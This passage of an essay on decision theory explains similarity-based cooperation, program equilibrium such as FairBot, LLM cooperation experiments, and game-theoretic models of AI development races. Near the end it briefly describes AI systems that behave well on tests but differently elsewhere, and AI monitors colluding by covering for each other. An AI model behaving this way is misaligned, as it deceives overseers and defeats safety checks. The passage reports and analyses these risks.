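One of their examples is a version of the Traveler's Dilemma. Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices are equal, each seller gets that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price gets that price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. Suppose *b* = 0.45:

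- **From 5 to 4:** 0.45 × 4 + 0.55 × 6 = 5.1, which is more than 5
- **From 4 to 3:** 0.45 × 3 + 0.55 × 5 = 4.1, which is more than 4
- **From 3 to 2:** 0.45 × 2 + 0.55 × 4 = 3.1, which is more than 3
- **From 2 to 5:** 0.45 × 5 + 0.55 × 0 = 2.25, which is more than 2

The sellers undercut each other because they are only partly alike, but they are still similar enough that they don't stay at the lowest price. The game has no equilibrium for any *b* between 0.4 and 0.5, even with mixed strategies. When *b* is above 2/3, the only equilibrium is for both sellers to name the highest price.

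Another of their games, which resembles rock, paper, scissors with a reward for matching, has no equilibrium at any *b* strictly between 0 and 1. Symmetric games with two players and two acts, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Chicken, always have at least one equilibrium.

### Kantian, dependency and evidential equilibrium

The economist John Roemer proposed *Kantian equilibrium* in 2010. In a symmetric game, each player considers only changes that everyone would make together. This assumes a complete link between the players (*b* = 1), so the result for exact copies applies and they choose the best common strategy. A person could also follow the concept as a moral rule, in the spirit of Kant's demand to act only on principles that everyone could adopt, but it would then no longer predict what players who don't follow the rule will do.

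The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's *dependency equilibrium* allows any pattern of links between the players' acts. It is a joint belief about what all the players will do. Each act that a player might choose under this belief must have the highest expected payoff, conditional on choosing it. Suppose Row and Column both believe that they will almost certainly both cooperate, with a tiny chance ε that both will defect. Each then expects a payoff of 1 conditional on cooperating and 0 conditional on defecting. As ε shrinks to zero, this belief becomes certainty that both will cooperate, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. The tiny chance of defection is needed because a probability conditional on an act that never happens is undefined.

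Mutual defection is a dependency equilibrium too, supported by the belief that the players' choices are independent. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) extends Spohn's concept to players who are unsure of one another's values and circumstances and who live in parts of the universe that cannot affect one another. In this model, any outcome that leaves some players better off than a Nash equilibrium, and none worse off, is a dependency equilibrium. If the players' acts are independent, only Nash equilibria remain.

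This result makes cooperation possible in a great many games but does little to predict whether it will occur. The joint belief is part of the equilibrium, so nothing outside the equilibrium determines how strongly the players' choices are correlated. Spohn defends the concept as an account of rational choice by appealing to causal links between the players' decision processes. Someone who accepts that defense still has to find out which links exist in a given case.

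Al-Nowaihi and Dhami's *evidential equilibrium* (2015) likewise describes games between players who follow EDT, so the links between players are their beliefs about what their own acts reveal. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues write in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) that it was meant to describe more accurately how people decide. Its merits therefore depend on whether people's beliefs about others change with their own choices.

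### Learning that the other player is alike

Meulemans and colleagues, a team based mainly at Google, ask where such beliefs might come from. Most theories of learning separate an agent from the world it learns about, but the agents in their model predict their own acts along with everything else. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole *universe*, including how the agent behaves and how other agents respond. By acting, the agent learns something about which universe it is in, and so about any agents that resemble it. It takes this into account when it chooses, as EDT recommends.

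In one example, two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. They care only about the current round, so fear of retaliation doesn't affect their choices. Neither knows that the other is a copy, but each initially assigns probability α to this. If the other is not a copy, each assumes that its policy was drawn at random from the same pool as their own.

Suppose both defect for the first *k* rounds, and let *m* be the probability that a policy from the pool would do so. If the agents are copies, only one policy had to behave this way. If they are not, two separate policies did. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the other agent is a copy is now:

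α / (α + (1 − α) × *m*)

The agents start cooperating when this probability rises above 1/2. It plays the role of *b*, and the threshold is the same as before.

For instance, suppose α is 5 percent, 1 percent of the pool always defects, and half of the remaining policies drop out in each round by cooperating. After four rounds of mutual defection, each agent assigns a probability of 42 percent to facing a copy. After five rounds the probability reaches 56 percent, and both cooperate from then on. But if 10 percent of the pool always defects, the probability never gets above 35 percent, and the agents defect forever. The agents are exact copies in both cases, but in the second their shared history is weaker evidence that they face a copy and not an unrelated defector.

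Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents of this kind eventually play arbitrarily close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. The proof requires that every agent initially give nonzero probability to the universe it is actually in, which includes the agent itself, and never rule out any of its own actions.

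An *embedded equilibrium* also requires all the players to use the same account of what would happen if one of them acted differently. This account comes from a *dependency distribution*, which lists the possible universes and their probabilities. Nature or a designer has to supply this distribution. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an embedded equilibrium if the distribution makes the players copies of each other. Any Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium if the distribution holds the other players' policies fixed. In repeated games where everyone sees all past acts, agents that start with identical beliefs eventually behave almost as an embedded equilibrium requires.

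Subjective embedded equilibrium can rule out almost nothing when agents must also learn which actions bring reward. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies is then such an equilibrium for some set of beliefs. For example, an agent that wrongly believes changing course would be disastrous never changes course, so it never discovers its mistake. The same problem arises for agents that treat themselves as separate from the world.

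### Do simple explanations favor copies?

The value of α matters a great deal in the example, and Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents have a principled reason to make it large. Their ideal agent uses a *Solomonoff prior*, which gives more weight to universes that a shorter computer program can describe; each extra bit halves the weight. A program for a universe with two identical agents can describe the agent once and include an instruction to use that description twice. If describing one agent takes 100 bits, adding a different agent of similar complexity takes roughly another 100 bits, so that particular universe gets about 2^100 times less weight than the one with identical agents.

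Under any Solomonoff prior, an agent's beliefs about its own policy and about its surroundings are provably never fully independent. For some combinations of policy and surroundings, the connection is arbitrarily strong. This holds whichever programming language is used to measure the length of explanations. Expecting others to resemble oneself therefore follows from preferring simple explanations, so it doesn't have to be assumed separately to produce cooperation.

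However, the theorem does not show that α, or *b*, is large enough in any given game. A particular unrelated partner may be 2^100 times less likely than a copy, but there are about 2^100 possible partners of that length, so their combined probability can offset much of the copy's advantage. Always defecting is also a very simple policy, so the same prior gives it considerable weight, which makes rounds of mutual defection less useful as evidence. A preference for simplicity gives agents a reason to take the possibility of a copy seriously, but it is not enough by itself to justify cooperating.

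### Where does the link come from?

Critics can object that these concepts assume the link between players that their results depend on. Kundu and colleagues define *b* from each player's own perspective, and their equilibrium test takes its value as given. Dependency equilibrium does not determine the joint belief, and embedded equilibrium takes the dependency distribution as an input. The learning model does let experience change the agents' beliefs, but its result still depends on α and the pool of policies.

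A record of similar behavior is not enough to determine *b*, because players can match almost every time, as in Sobel's case, even when neither would switch if the other did. Even a score computed from the players' programs would work only if it measured the parts of their reasoning that matter in this game.

Defenders can answer that Nash's test also involves an assumption about links, since it sets *b* to zero. Kundu and colleagues argue that independence is a poor default for AI agents that may share the same decision-making module. Their argument is a good reason to doubt predictions based on such agents being independent, but it gives a causal reasoner no reason to cooperate.

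Kundu and colleagues accept that a causal reasoner who sees similarity as mere correlation will defect at any value of *b*. The threshold of 1/2 therefore predicts cooperation only between players who take that correlation into account when deciding. Such a player should set *b* near zero against one who ignores it, no matter how similar the two are in other ways.

The decision rule matters just as much in Meulemans and colleagues' work. They chose an evidential rule partly because it lets agents reach cooperation in ways that a causal rule rules out. Agents that follow this rule but treat their own policy as independent of everyone else's learn to play roughly a Nash equilibrium in repeated games, so they defect in the example above. Cooperation between the copies thus depends on both the evidential rule and a strong enough initial belief that they may be alike.

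A mistaken belief about causes can have the same effect. Meulemans and colleagues describe an ordinary agent, separate from its environment, that suspects the environment copies its actions. If two such agents play each other and their initial suspicion is strong enough, both end up cooperating, because each wrongly believes that its cooperation causes the other's.

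## Conditional commitments and readable code

If agents can read each other's code, one agent's commitment to cooperate can cause the other to cooperate. Suppose two owners each write a program to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma for them. Each program receives the other's source code, and then both choose whether to cooperate or defect. An owner who submits a different program changes what the other program reads, which may change what that program does.

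### Cooperating only with a copy

The simplest program of this kind cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. It goes back to a 1984 paper by the economist Preston McAfee. If both owners submit it, each gets 1. If Row's owner submits anything else, Column's program defects and Row gets at most 0, so neither owner has a reason to switch.

Moshe Tennenholtz named this situation a *program equilibrium* in 2004. It is a Nash equilibrium in which the owners choose programs instead of acts, so neither can gain by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same. Two programs that always defect also form a program equilibrium, so readable code adds a cooperative equilibrium without removing the one in which both defect.

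Cooperation that depends on two programs having identical code is brittle. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that a stray comment in one program would make both defect, as would writing one in C++ and the other in Python. Two owners who both want to cooperate would have to agree on the exact text first.

Readable code can also support very bad outcomes. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem like the one for repeated games. It shows that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least its *minimax* payoff, the most it can get against an opponent trying to minimize that payoff. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues note in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) that some of these outcomes are much worse for everyone than the Nash equilibria of the original game.

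In Chicken, for example, with the payoffs given earlier, a driver's best response to someone who always goes straight is to yield and get −1. Suppose both owners submit the same program, which goes straight with probability 0.3 against a copy of itself and always goes straight against any other program. The programs crash 9% of the time, and each gets −0.9 on average. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, they would crash only 1% of the time and get −0.1 on average. But an owner who submitted a different program would get at most −1, so neither switches.

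### FairBot

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. Mihály Bárász and colleagues described such programs in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). The best known, *FairBot*, looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because it finds a short proof that the program will cooperate. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, it finds no such proof for a program that always defects, so it defects too. For the same reason, no program can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates.

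It is harder to see that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Each seems to need proof that the other will cooperate before it does so itself, so it looks as if both searches will fail and both programs will defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

Two FairBots in fact cooperate, because of a result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. *Löb's theorem* says that if a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the argument, which runs like this:

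1. Suppose that P is provable. FairBot will then find a proof that its opponent, another FairBot, cooperates.
2. FairBot's code tells it to cooperate when it finds such a proof, so P is true.
3. The first two steps rely only on FairBot's code, so the proof system can reproduce them. It can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
5. Both FairBots find a proof of P and cooperate.

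The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "if S is provable, then P is true", and suppose that S is provable. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S is provable. Together, S and the fact that S is provable give a proof of P, and we have assumed that P is true if it is provable. So if S is provable, then P is true. This is what S says, so we have proved S, and P follows. Neither FairBot has to assume without proof that the other will cooperate.

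### Programs that a computer could run

The original FairBot may search through proofs of any length, so no computer could run it. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. This version implies that FairBots limited to proofs of up to *k* characters still cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough.

Two programs can cooperate even if they are not alike. Critch's result covers any two that cooperate when they find a proof that the other will, provided that their search limits are high enough and that they allow longer proofs for opponents with longer code. Both owners submitting FairBot is also a program equilibrium, because an owner could do better than mutual cooperation only if their program defected while FairBot cooperated, and that cannot happen.

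In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to confirm that these limited FairBots cooperate. They also studied FairBot's mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more trusting than FairBot. The reason is the same argument as for FairBot, with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped throughout.

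When FairBot meets CupodBot, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Swapping cooperation and defection turns each program into the other, so the two must act differently. Since no program can exploit FairBot, it must be the one that defects. A program's default act is therefore a poor guide to how it will play.

FairBot can also fail to detect that another program would cooperate. Some programs cooperate only because their own search for a proof has failed. FairBot would have to prove that this search fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof can fit within FairBot's own limit. The searches are also slow. Duclaux and colleagues considered them impractical to run, so they worked out mathematically what each program would do.

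A program can avoid proofs by running the other program to see what it does. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld published a solution, a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's simulated move. Each layer of simulation has a chance ε of being the last, so the process ends, after 20 layers on average if ε = 0.05. Two such programs always cooperate, because the innermost one cooperates and every other layer copies it.

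Suppose that Row cooperates with probability *c* against this program. Column's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*c*. With the standard payoffs, Row expects:

2 × (ε + (1 − ε)*c*) − *c* = 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*c*

Row's average payoff rises with *c* whenever ε is below 1/2, so Row does best by always cooperating. Unlike FairBot, the program is slightly exploitable, since an opponent that always defects gets 2ε from it on average.

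*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) concerns what happens when owners choose different methods. FairBot and Oesterheld's simulating program can cooperate by the same logic as two FairBots. If FairBot could prove that the simulating program cooperates, FairBot would cooperate, and the simulating program would copy it. By Löb's theorem, FairBot can therefore prove that the simulating program cooperates.

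### Cooperating on the strength of one number

Owners may not want to reveal their code, so Oesterheld and colleagues give each program only a score for how different the two programs are. In their simplest example, each owner picks a threshold, and their program cooperates if its score is at or below the threshold. The score is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program.

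Suppose that cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. If both owners choose a threshold of 1, both programs always cooperate. If Row's owner lowers Row's threshold to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1, and Row cooperates 80 percent of the time and Column 90 percent. Row can defect more often only by becoming less like Column, which makes Column defect more often too. Row gains 0.2 from its own defections but loses 0.3 from Column's, so the change lowers Row's payoff by 0.1.

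In the standard game, where cooperating gives the other player 2, Row would lose 0.2, exactly offsetting its gain. Column's cooperation falls half as fast as Row's, which matches the threshold of *b* = 1/2 for similar players. But the link here is causal, because the owner's choice of threshold changes the score that Column's program receives.

With a suitable measure of difference, such scores can sustain every outcome that full access to the code can. A natural measure, which treats both players alike and gives copies the lowest score, allows fewer outcomes. Under one further technical condition, the best equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma then gives both players the same payoff. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium in the example, since both owners can choose thresholds of zero or less.

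Learning programs may therefore fail to find the better outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which full cooperation gives each player −1 and full defection −5. When the networks took turns adapting to each other from a random start, they generally ended up defecting. The researchers then tried training each network beforehand to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents. With this pretraining, 26 of 28 pairs settled on partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all the runs was about −2.8.

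Limited information supports cooperation only if it reveals what the other program will do. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both owners can change how their programs act without changing the information the other program receives, only the Nash equilibria of the original game remain, at least when the owners do not randomise between programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection. An AI system that behaves well on every test its rivals can run, but differently elsewhere, would undermine cooperation in this way.

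Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight kinds of program, in which the kinds that earned more became more common. When the programs could identify their opponents exactly, every population reached mutual cooperation. With partial information, the shift from defection to cooperation was abrupt. When programs needed to be 80 percent confident before cooperating, all the populations defected if information removed 47 percent of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, and all cooperated if it removed 48 percent.

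Duclaux and colleagues regard this as a warning. Some safety methods have AI agents check one another's work, and "cooperation" between those agents would mean covering for each other.

### Does a causal reasoner need another theory?

Critch concludes from FairBot's success that CDT is not an adequate framework for programs that reason about one another's code. If two FairBots, Row and Column, run on computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment, what Column prints has no effect on what Row prints. From a causal point of view, Column could therefore gain 1 by printing "defect" instead of "cooperate". But Row cooperates only after proving that Column will, so Column cannot defect while Row cooperates.

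DiGiovanni argues that program equilibrium does not require a non-causal theory. An owner's choice of program causes the other program to read certain code, which causes it to act in a certain way. Here are Row's payoffs for two programs its owner might submit:

| | Column submits FairBot | Column always defects | Column always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row submits FairBot** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
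| **Row always defects** | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If these are the only possibilities, CDT recommends FairBot whenever the owner thinks Column is more likely to submit FairBot than a program that always cooperates. The owner can reasonably expect this, because FairBot never does worse than always cooperating against any of the three programs.

DiGiovanni is right about an owner who chooses a program before anyone reads it, and Critch's challenge applies to a program that must choose an act afterward. Suppose Row's owner submits a program that reads FairBot's code and then applies CDT. The program treats FairBot's answer as fixed, so it defects. FairBot therefore finds no proof that Row will cooperate and defects too. A program that applied FDT would treat FairBot's answer as dependent on its own output, so it would cooperate. FairBot would also cooperate if it could prove this.

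Timing matters most for an AI system that is itself the program its rivals read. It has a reason to make itself cooperate conditionally only if it can rewrite its code before they read it, just as the causal reasoner that is about to be copied has a reason to do so only if it can change itself before the copying.

In the comments on DiGiovanni's essay, the user interstice objects that a causal reasoner who commits to acting as a non-causal theory recommends has in effect adopted that theory. DiGiovanni answers that such a reasoner still differs from a non-causal one when the commitment has no causal influence on anyone else. A causal reasoner who submits FairBot today would still defect tomorrow against a twin that could not read its code, while an FDT agent would cooperate in both cases.

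Readable code therefore makes the choice of decision theory less important for predicting the outcome, if the agents can choose their programs in time and prove that they will run them. It helps less when the agents want different cooperative outcomes, because each may commit to a demand that the other's program rejects.

### What language models do with such tools

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can use readable code. They first showed models the code of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model answered correctly about 88 percent of the time, even when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names.

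Pairs of agents built on the model Kimi K2 then wrote programs to play for them. Each agent wrote ten versions of its program, and from the second version on, it saw its opponent's previous code before writing. The first versions analysed their opponents' code the most, and later versions did so much less. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved toward simple strategies such as tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Each match lasted ten rounds, so the programs could reward and punish each other without reading any code. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about one-shot games.

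Agents can also make conditional commitments without showing their code, for example by handing the decision to a *mediator* with a published plan. Suppose the mediator cooperates on behalf of both players if both delegate to it, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player does.

Another way is to sign a *contract*. If each player must pay the other 1.5 for defecting, the standard payoffs become:

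| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **Row defects** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating now dominates, so a causal reasoner who has signed the contract will cooperate.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mediation and contracts with repetition and reputation. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game and a *trust game*, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. The players were GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers told each player to maximise its own points and tried every combination of models.

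For mediation and contracts, every player proposed a plan, the players voted, and they then decided whether to use the winning plan. In the repeated games, each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, and players saw what had happened in the last three rounds. In the reputation games, each player had new partners every round and saw how those partners had behaved in the past. In one version, players also saw how their partners' earlier partners had behaved.

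Without any of these mechanisms, the recent models nearly always defected, whether or not they used step-by-step reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, often cooperated. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result after a simulation in which models that scored better became more common.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | Better-scoring models more common |
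|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partners' own behavior only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Competition between models reduced cooperation when no mechanism supported it, but made cooperation nearly universal under repetition, mediation and contracts. The models' stated reasons for their choices were mostly their own payoffs and what would be an equilibrium, and seldom fairness or social norms. Each mechanism gives cooperation a causal benefit, so these results can be explained without non-causal reasoning.

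In theory, all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation, so the differences come from how well the models used them. Contracts worked well partly because a group needed only one good proposal. Mediation worked less well because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when the winning plan was sound. Reputation did worst, and telling the players more about the past made it less effective. In those games, the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners with no history.

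## What linked choices change in a race

Rival AI companies and governments can't usually read one another's code, and there may be no mediator or court that can bind them. Any link between their choices would have to come from something else, such as similar reasoning. Whether such a link would change the outcome of a race depends on the payoffs. In a simple model, the race to build superintelligent AI is a Prisoner's Dilemma only if the danger of building is fairly low, though people often call it one.

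### When is a race a Prisoner's Dilemma?

Suppose two developers, Row and Column, can each build a superintelligent system or pause. The first to succeed gains W and the other loses W. If anyone builds, there is a probability *q* that the first system escapes control and each developer loses D. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first. If both pause, each gets 0.

If Column builds, the risk of disaster exists whatever Row does, so Row gains (1 − *q*)W by building too. If Column pauses, Row still gains (1 − *q*)W by building, but it also creates a risk that costs it *q*D on average. Building therefore dominates only if (1 − *q*)W is greater than *q*D, which means:

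*q* < W/(W + D)

Below this threshold, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Above it, the race is a Stag Hunt, because neither developer wants to build if the other will pause. If a disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. Here are Row's payoffs on either side of the threshold when W = 1 and D = 9:

| Chance of disaster | Both pause | Only Row builds | Only Column builds | Both build |
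|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.5 | −1.4 | −0.45 |
| 20% | 0 | −1 | −2.6 | −1.8 |

The essay *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* calls pausing a "robustly dominated strategy". That claim is true in this model at 5 percent but false at 20 percent.

In the model, only the first system can cause a disaster. If the second could cause one too, with the same independent probability, a developer would add to the danger by joining a race already under way. With D = 9W, pausing would then be better if *q* were above about 11 percent, whatever the rival did.

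### How much assurance is enough?

In a Stag Hunt, causal reasoners can pause together, but each must be confident enough that the other will pause. Row should pause if it thinks Column will pause with probability above (1 − *q*)W/(*q*D). With D = 9W, this threshold is 44 percent at *q* = 20 percent and 63 percent at *q* = 15 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as *q* falls toward 10 percent.

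In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would be a Stag Hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They reply that losing control of such a powerful system would be catastrophic, that building it could provoke a rival to attack before it was finished, and that it would give a few people at home enough power to overturn democracy. A state that took these dangers seriously would prefer that nobody build the system.

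It is less clear how much trust this requires. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. But in another of their examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If both outcomes are equally bad, the United States builds, and it would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too.

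Fear of losing raises how confident Row must be that Column will pause. It does not turn the Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma, because it doesn't change what Row should do if Column pauses. Suppose losing sets Row back 9W instead of W, as much as a disaster would. At *q* = 20 percent, Row now has to be 80 percent confident that Column will pause, up from 44 percent. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seems to see the stakes this way. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as saying that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

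Katzke and Futerman doubt that states could make promises strong enough to outweigh a threat to their survival. They put more weight on verification, which does not change the payoffs but lets each side see that the other is holding back. Verification may also expose military secrets to inspectors, and Katzke and Futerman cite research that attributes the rarity of arms control treaties to this risk. They expect the risk to be milder for superintelligence, because such a project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and the economy would not yet depend on it. That is harder to believe in 2026, when the companies closest to superintelligence sell versions of the same technology to the public.

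The two sides must also agree that the danger is high enough. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two laboratories that each have private evidence about an approaching risk. Either could gain by exaggerating the danger to slow its rival, so each has reason to distrust the other's warnings. Even compelling evidence may then fail to produce joint action, unless the laboratory receiving a warning is close to being able to check it itself.

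### Adding a link between the choices

Now suppose that Row follows EDT and that the developers' choices match with probability *p*. If Row pauses, it gets 0 when Column matches and −(1 − *q*)W − *q*D when Column doesn't. If Row builds, it gets −*q*D when Column matches and (1 − *q*)W − *q*D when Column doesn't. Pausing is better if:

*p*/(1 − *p*) > 2(1 − *q*)W/(*q*D)

With D = 9W, the two theories compare as follows:

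| Chance of disaster | CDT: Row pauses if the chance that Column pauses is above | EDT: Row pauses if the matching probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | never pauses | 0.96 |
| 5% | never pauses | 0.81 |
| 10% | indifferent even if certain | 0.67 |
| 15% | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.47 |

At 5 percent, the decision rule determines the outcome for players who are similar enough. Two causal reasoners will build no matter how much they trust each other, while two evidential reasoners with a matching probability of 0.9 will pause. At 20 percent, two causal reasoners who trust each other will also pause. The danger is then great enough that a 50 percent chance of an unrelated rival pausing is sufficient reason to pause, so the evidential threshold is below one half.

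Exact copies that follow EDT or FDT pause whenever there is any risk. For developers who are only partly alike, the equilibrium test of Kundu and colleagues gives a more complicated result than it does in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. At *q* = 5 percent, both pausing becomes an equilibrium once the similarity *b* reaches about 0.53, but both building remains one until *b* is about 0.68. Between these values, similarity in effect turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Two developers who are already racing could continue to race, even though each would stick to a joint pause if they had one.

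Fear of losing has the opposite effect on similar players in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If losing reduces a player's payoff by 9W and *q* is 5 percent, the matching probability EDT requires falls from 0.81 to 0.69. A race between two similar developers has a worse expected result for both, so Row has more to gain from a choice that Column is likely to share.

### Cold War precursors

The matching probability can also be high because Column observes Row. Suppose Column observes Row's choice before choosing, sees it correctly with probability *p*, and copies what it sees. Row's expected payoffs are the same as before, so the same formula applies, but now Row's choice causes Column's. At *q* = 5 percent, Row should pause, even if it reasons causally, when Column's intelligence service is right more than 81 percent of the time and Column always copies what the service reports.

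Steven Brams, Morton Davis and Philip Straffin made a similar argument about the nuclear arms race in 1979. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each superpower could detect the other's choice with some probability and copy it, and cooperation became rational if detection was reliable enough. In the race to build AI, the outcome then depends largely on whether Column would really copy Row. Above the 10 percent threshold, Column prefers to pause if it sees Row pause. Below it, Column would still rather build, so Row also needs a reason to believe that Column will stick to its policy of copying.

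In Nigel Howard's theory of *metagames*, published in 1971, players choose policies instead of acts. Suppose Column's policy is to copy whatever Row does, and Row's policy is to cooperate only if Column has that policy. Both then cooperate, and neither can gain by changing its policy alone. The idea resembles program equilibrium, but Howard's players have no source code to read. Two governments that wanted to use it would need some way to find out each other's policies.

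### Cutting corners on safety

Most developers have options between building as fast as possible and pausing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which every team builds but chooses how careful to be. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

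A team gets 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's system works, where *e* measures *enmity*. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A higher μ means skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.

Suppose none of the *n* teams knows how capable any team is, including itself. All choose the same safety level *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it also adds a risk ε of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(*en*). If this value is more than 1, the teams choose full safety.

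Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

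In these examples, more teams, more enmity and more information all make the race more dangerous. In the model, more enmity always increases the danger, but more teams or more information can sometimes reduce it. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can make the race safer, because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win. If skill matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own.

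The later paper *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that the harm from revealing rivals' capabilities depends on how decisive the race is. In a decisive race, a small lead nearly guarantees victory, and in the 2013 model any lead guarantees it. If a small lead gives only a modest advantage, public information makes the race safer on balance, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less.

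All these results assume that a team cuts corners while the others' policies stay the same. Now suppose that all the teams must share one policy, as exact copies would, and that none knows its capability. Lowering safety then gives no team an advantage. Each still wins with probability 1/*n*, and its expected payoff is:

*s* × (1 − *e*(*n* − 1)/*n*)

This rises with *s* at every level of enmity from 0 to 1, so the teams choose full safety. For example, if two teams have *e* = 1 and μ = 1, independent teams choose a safety level of one half and get 0.25 each on average, while copies choose full safety and get 0.5.

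Partial similarity also lowers the risk in this example, where the same equilibrium test gives a safety level of 1/(2(1 − *b*)). The chance of disaster falls from 50 percent at *b* = 0 to 38 percent at *b* = 0.2, 17 percent at *b* = 0.4 and zero at *b* = 0.5. A weak link between developers could therefore make a race safer even if it doesn't make them both pause.

### When one side knows it is ahead

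This result depends on the teams being in the same position. Suppose two copies with *e* = 1 and μ = 1 learn each other's capabilities, and one is ahead by a gap Δ. If both choose full safety, the leader wins. The trailing copy could overtake by lowering its safety by slightly more than Δ, and this would be worth the risk because it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The leader anticipates this and lowers its own safety to Δ, where the trailing copy no longer gains by overtaking. The winning system is therefore less safe when the gap is smaller, and the chance of disaster averages 67 percent.

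The two copies now have different inputs, so the trailing copy's decision to cut corners is only weak evidence about what the leader will do. Updateless copies would choose full safety in either position, because that is the policy they would have chosen before learning who was ahead. Each would get 0.5 on average instead of about 0.17.

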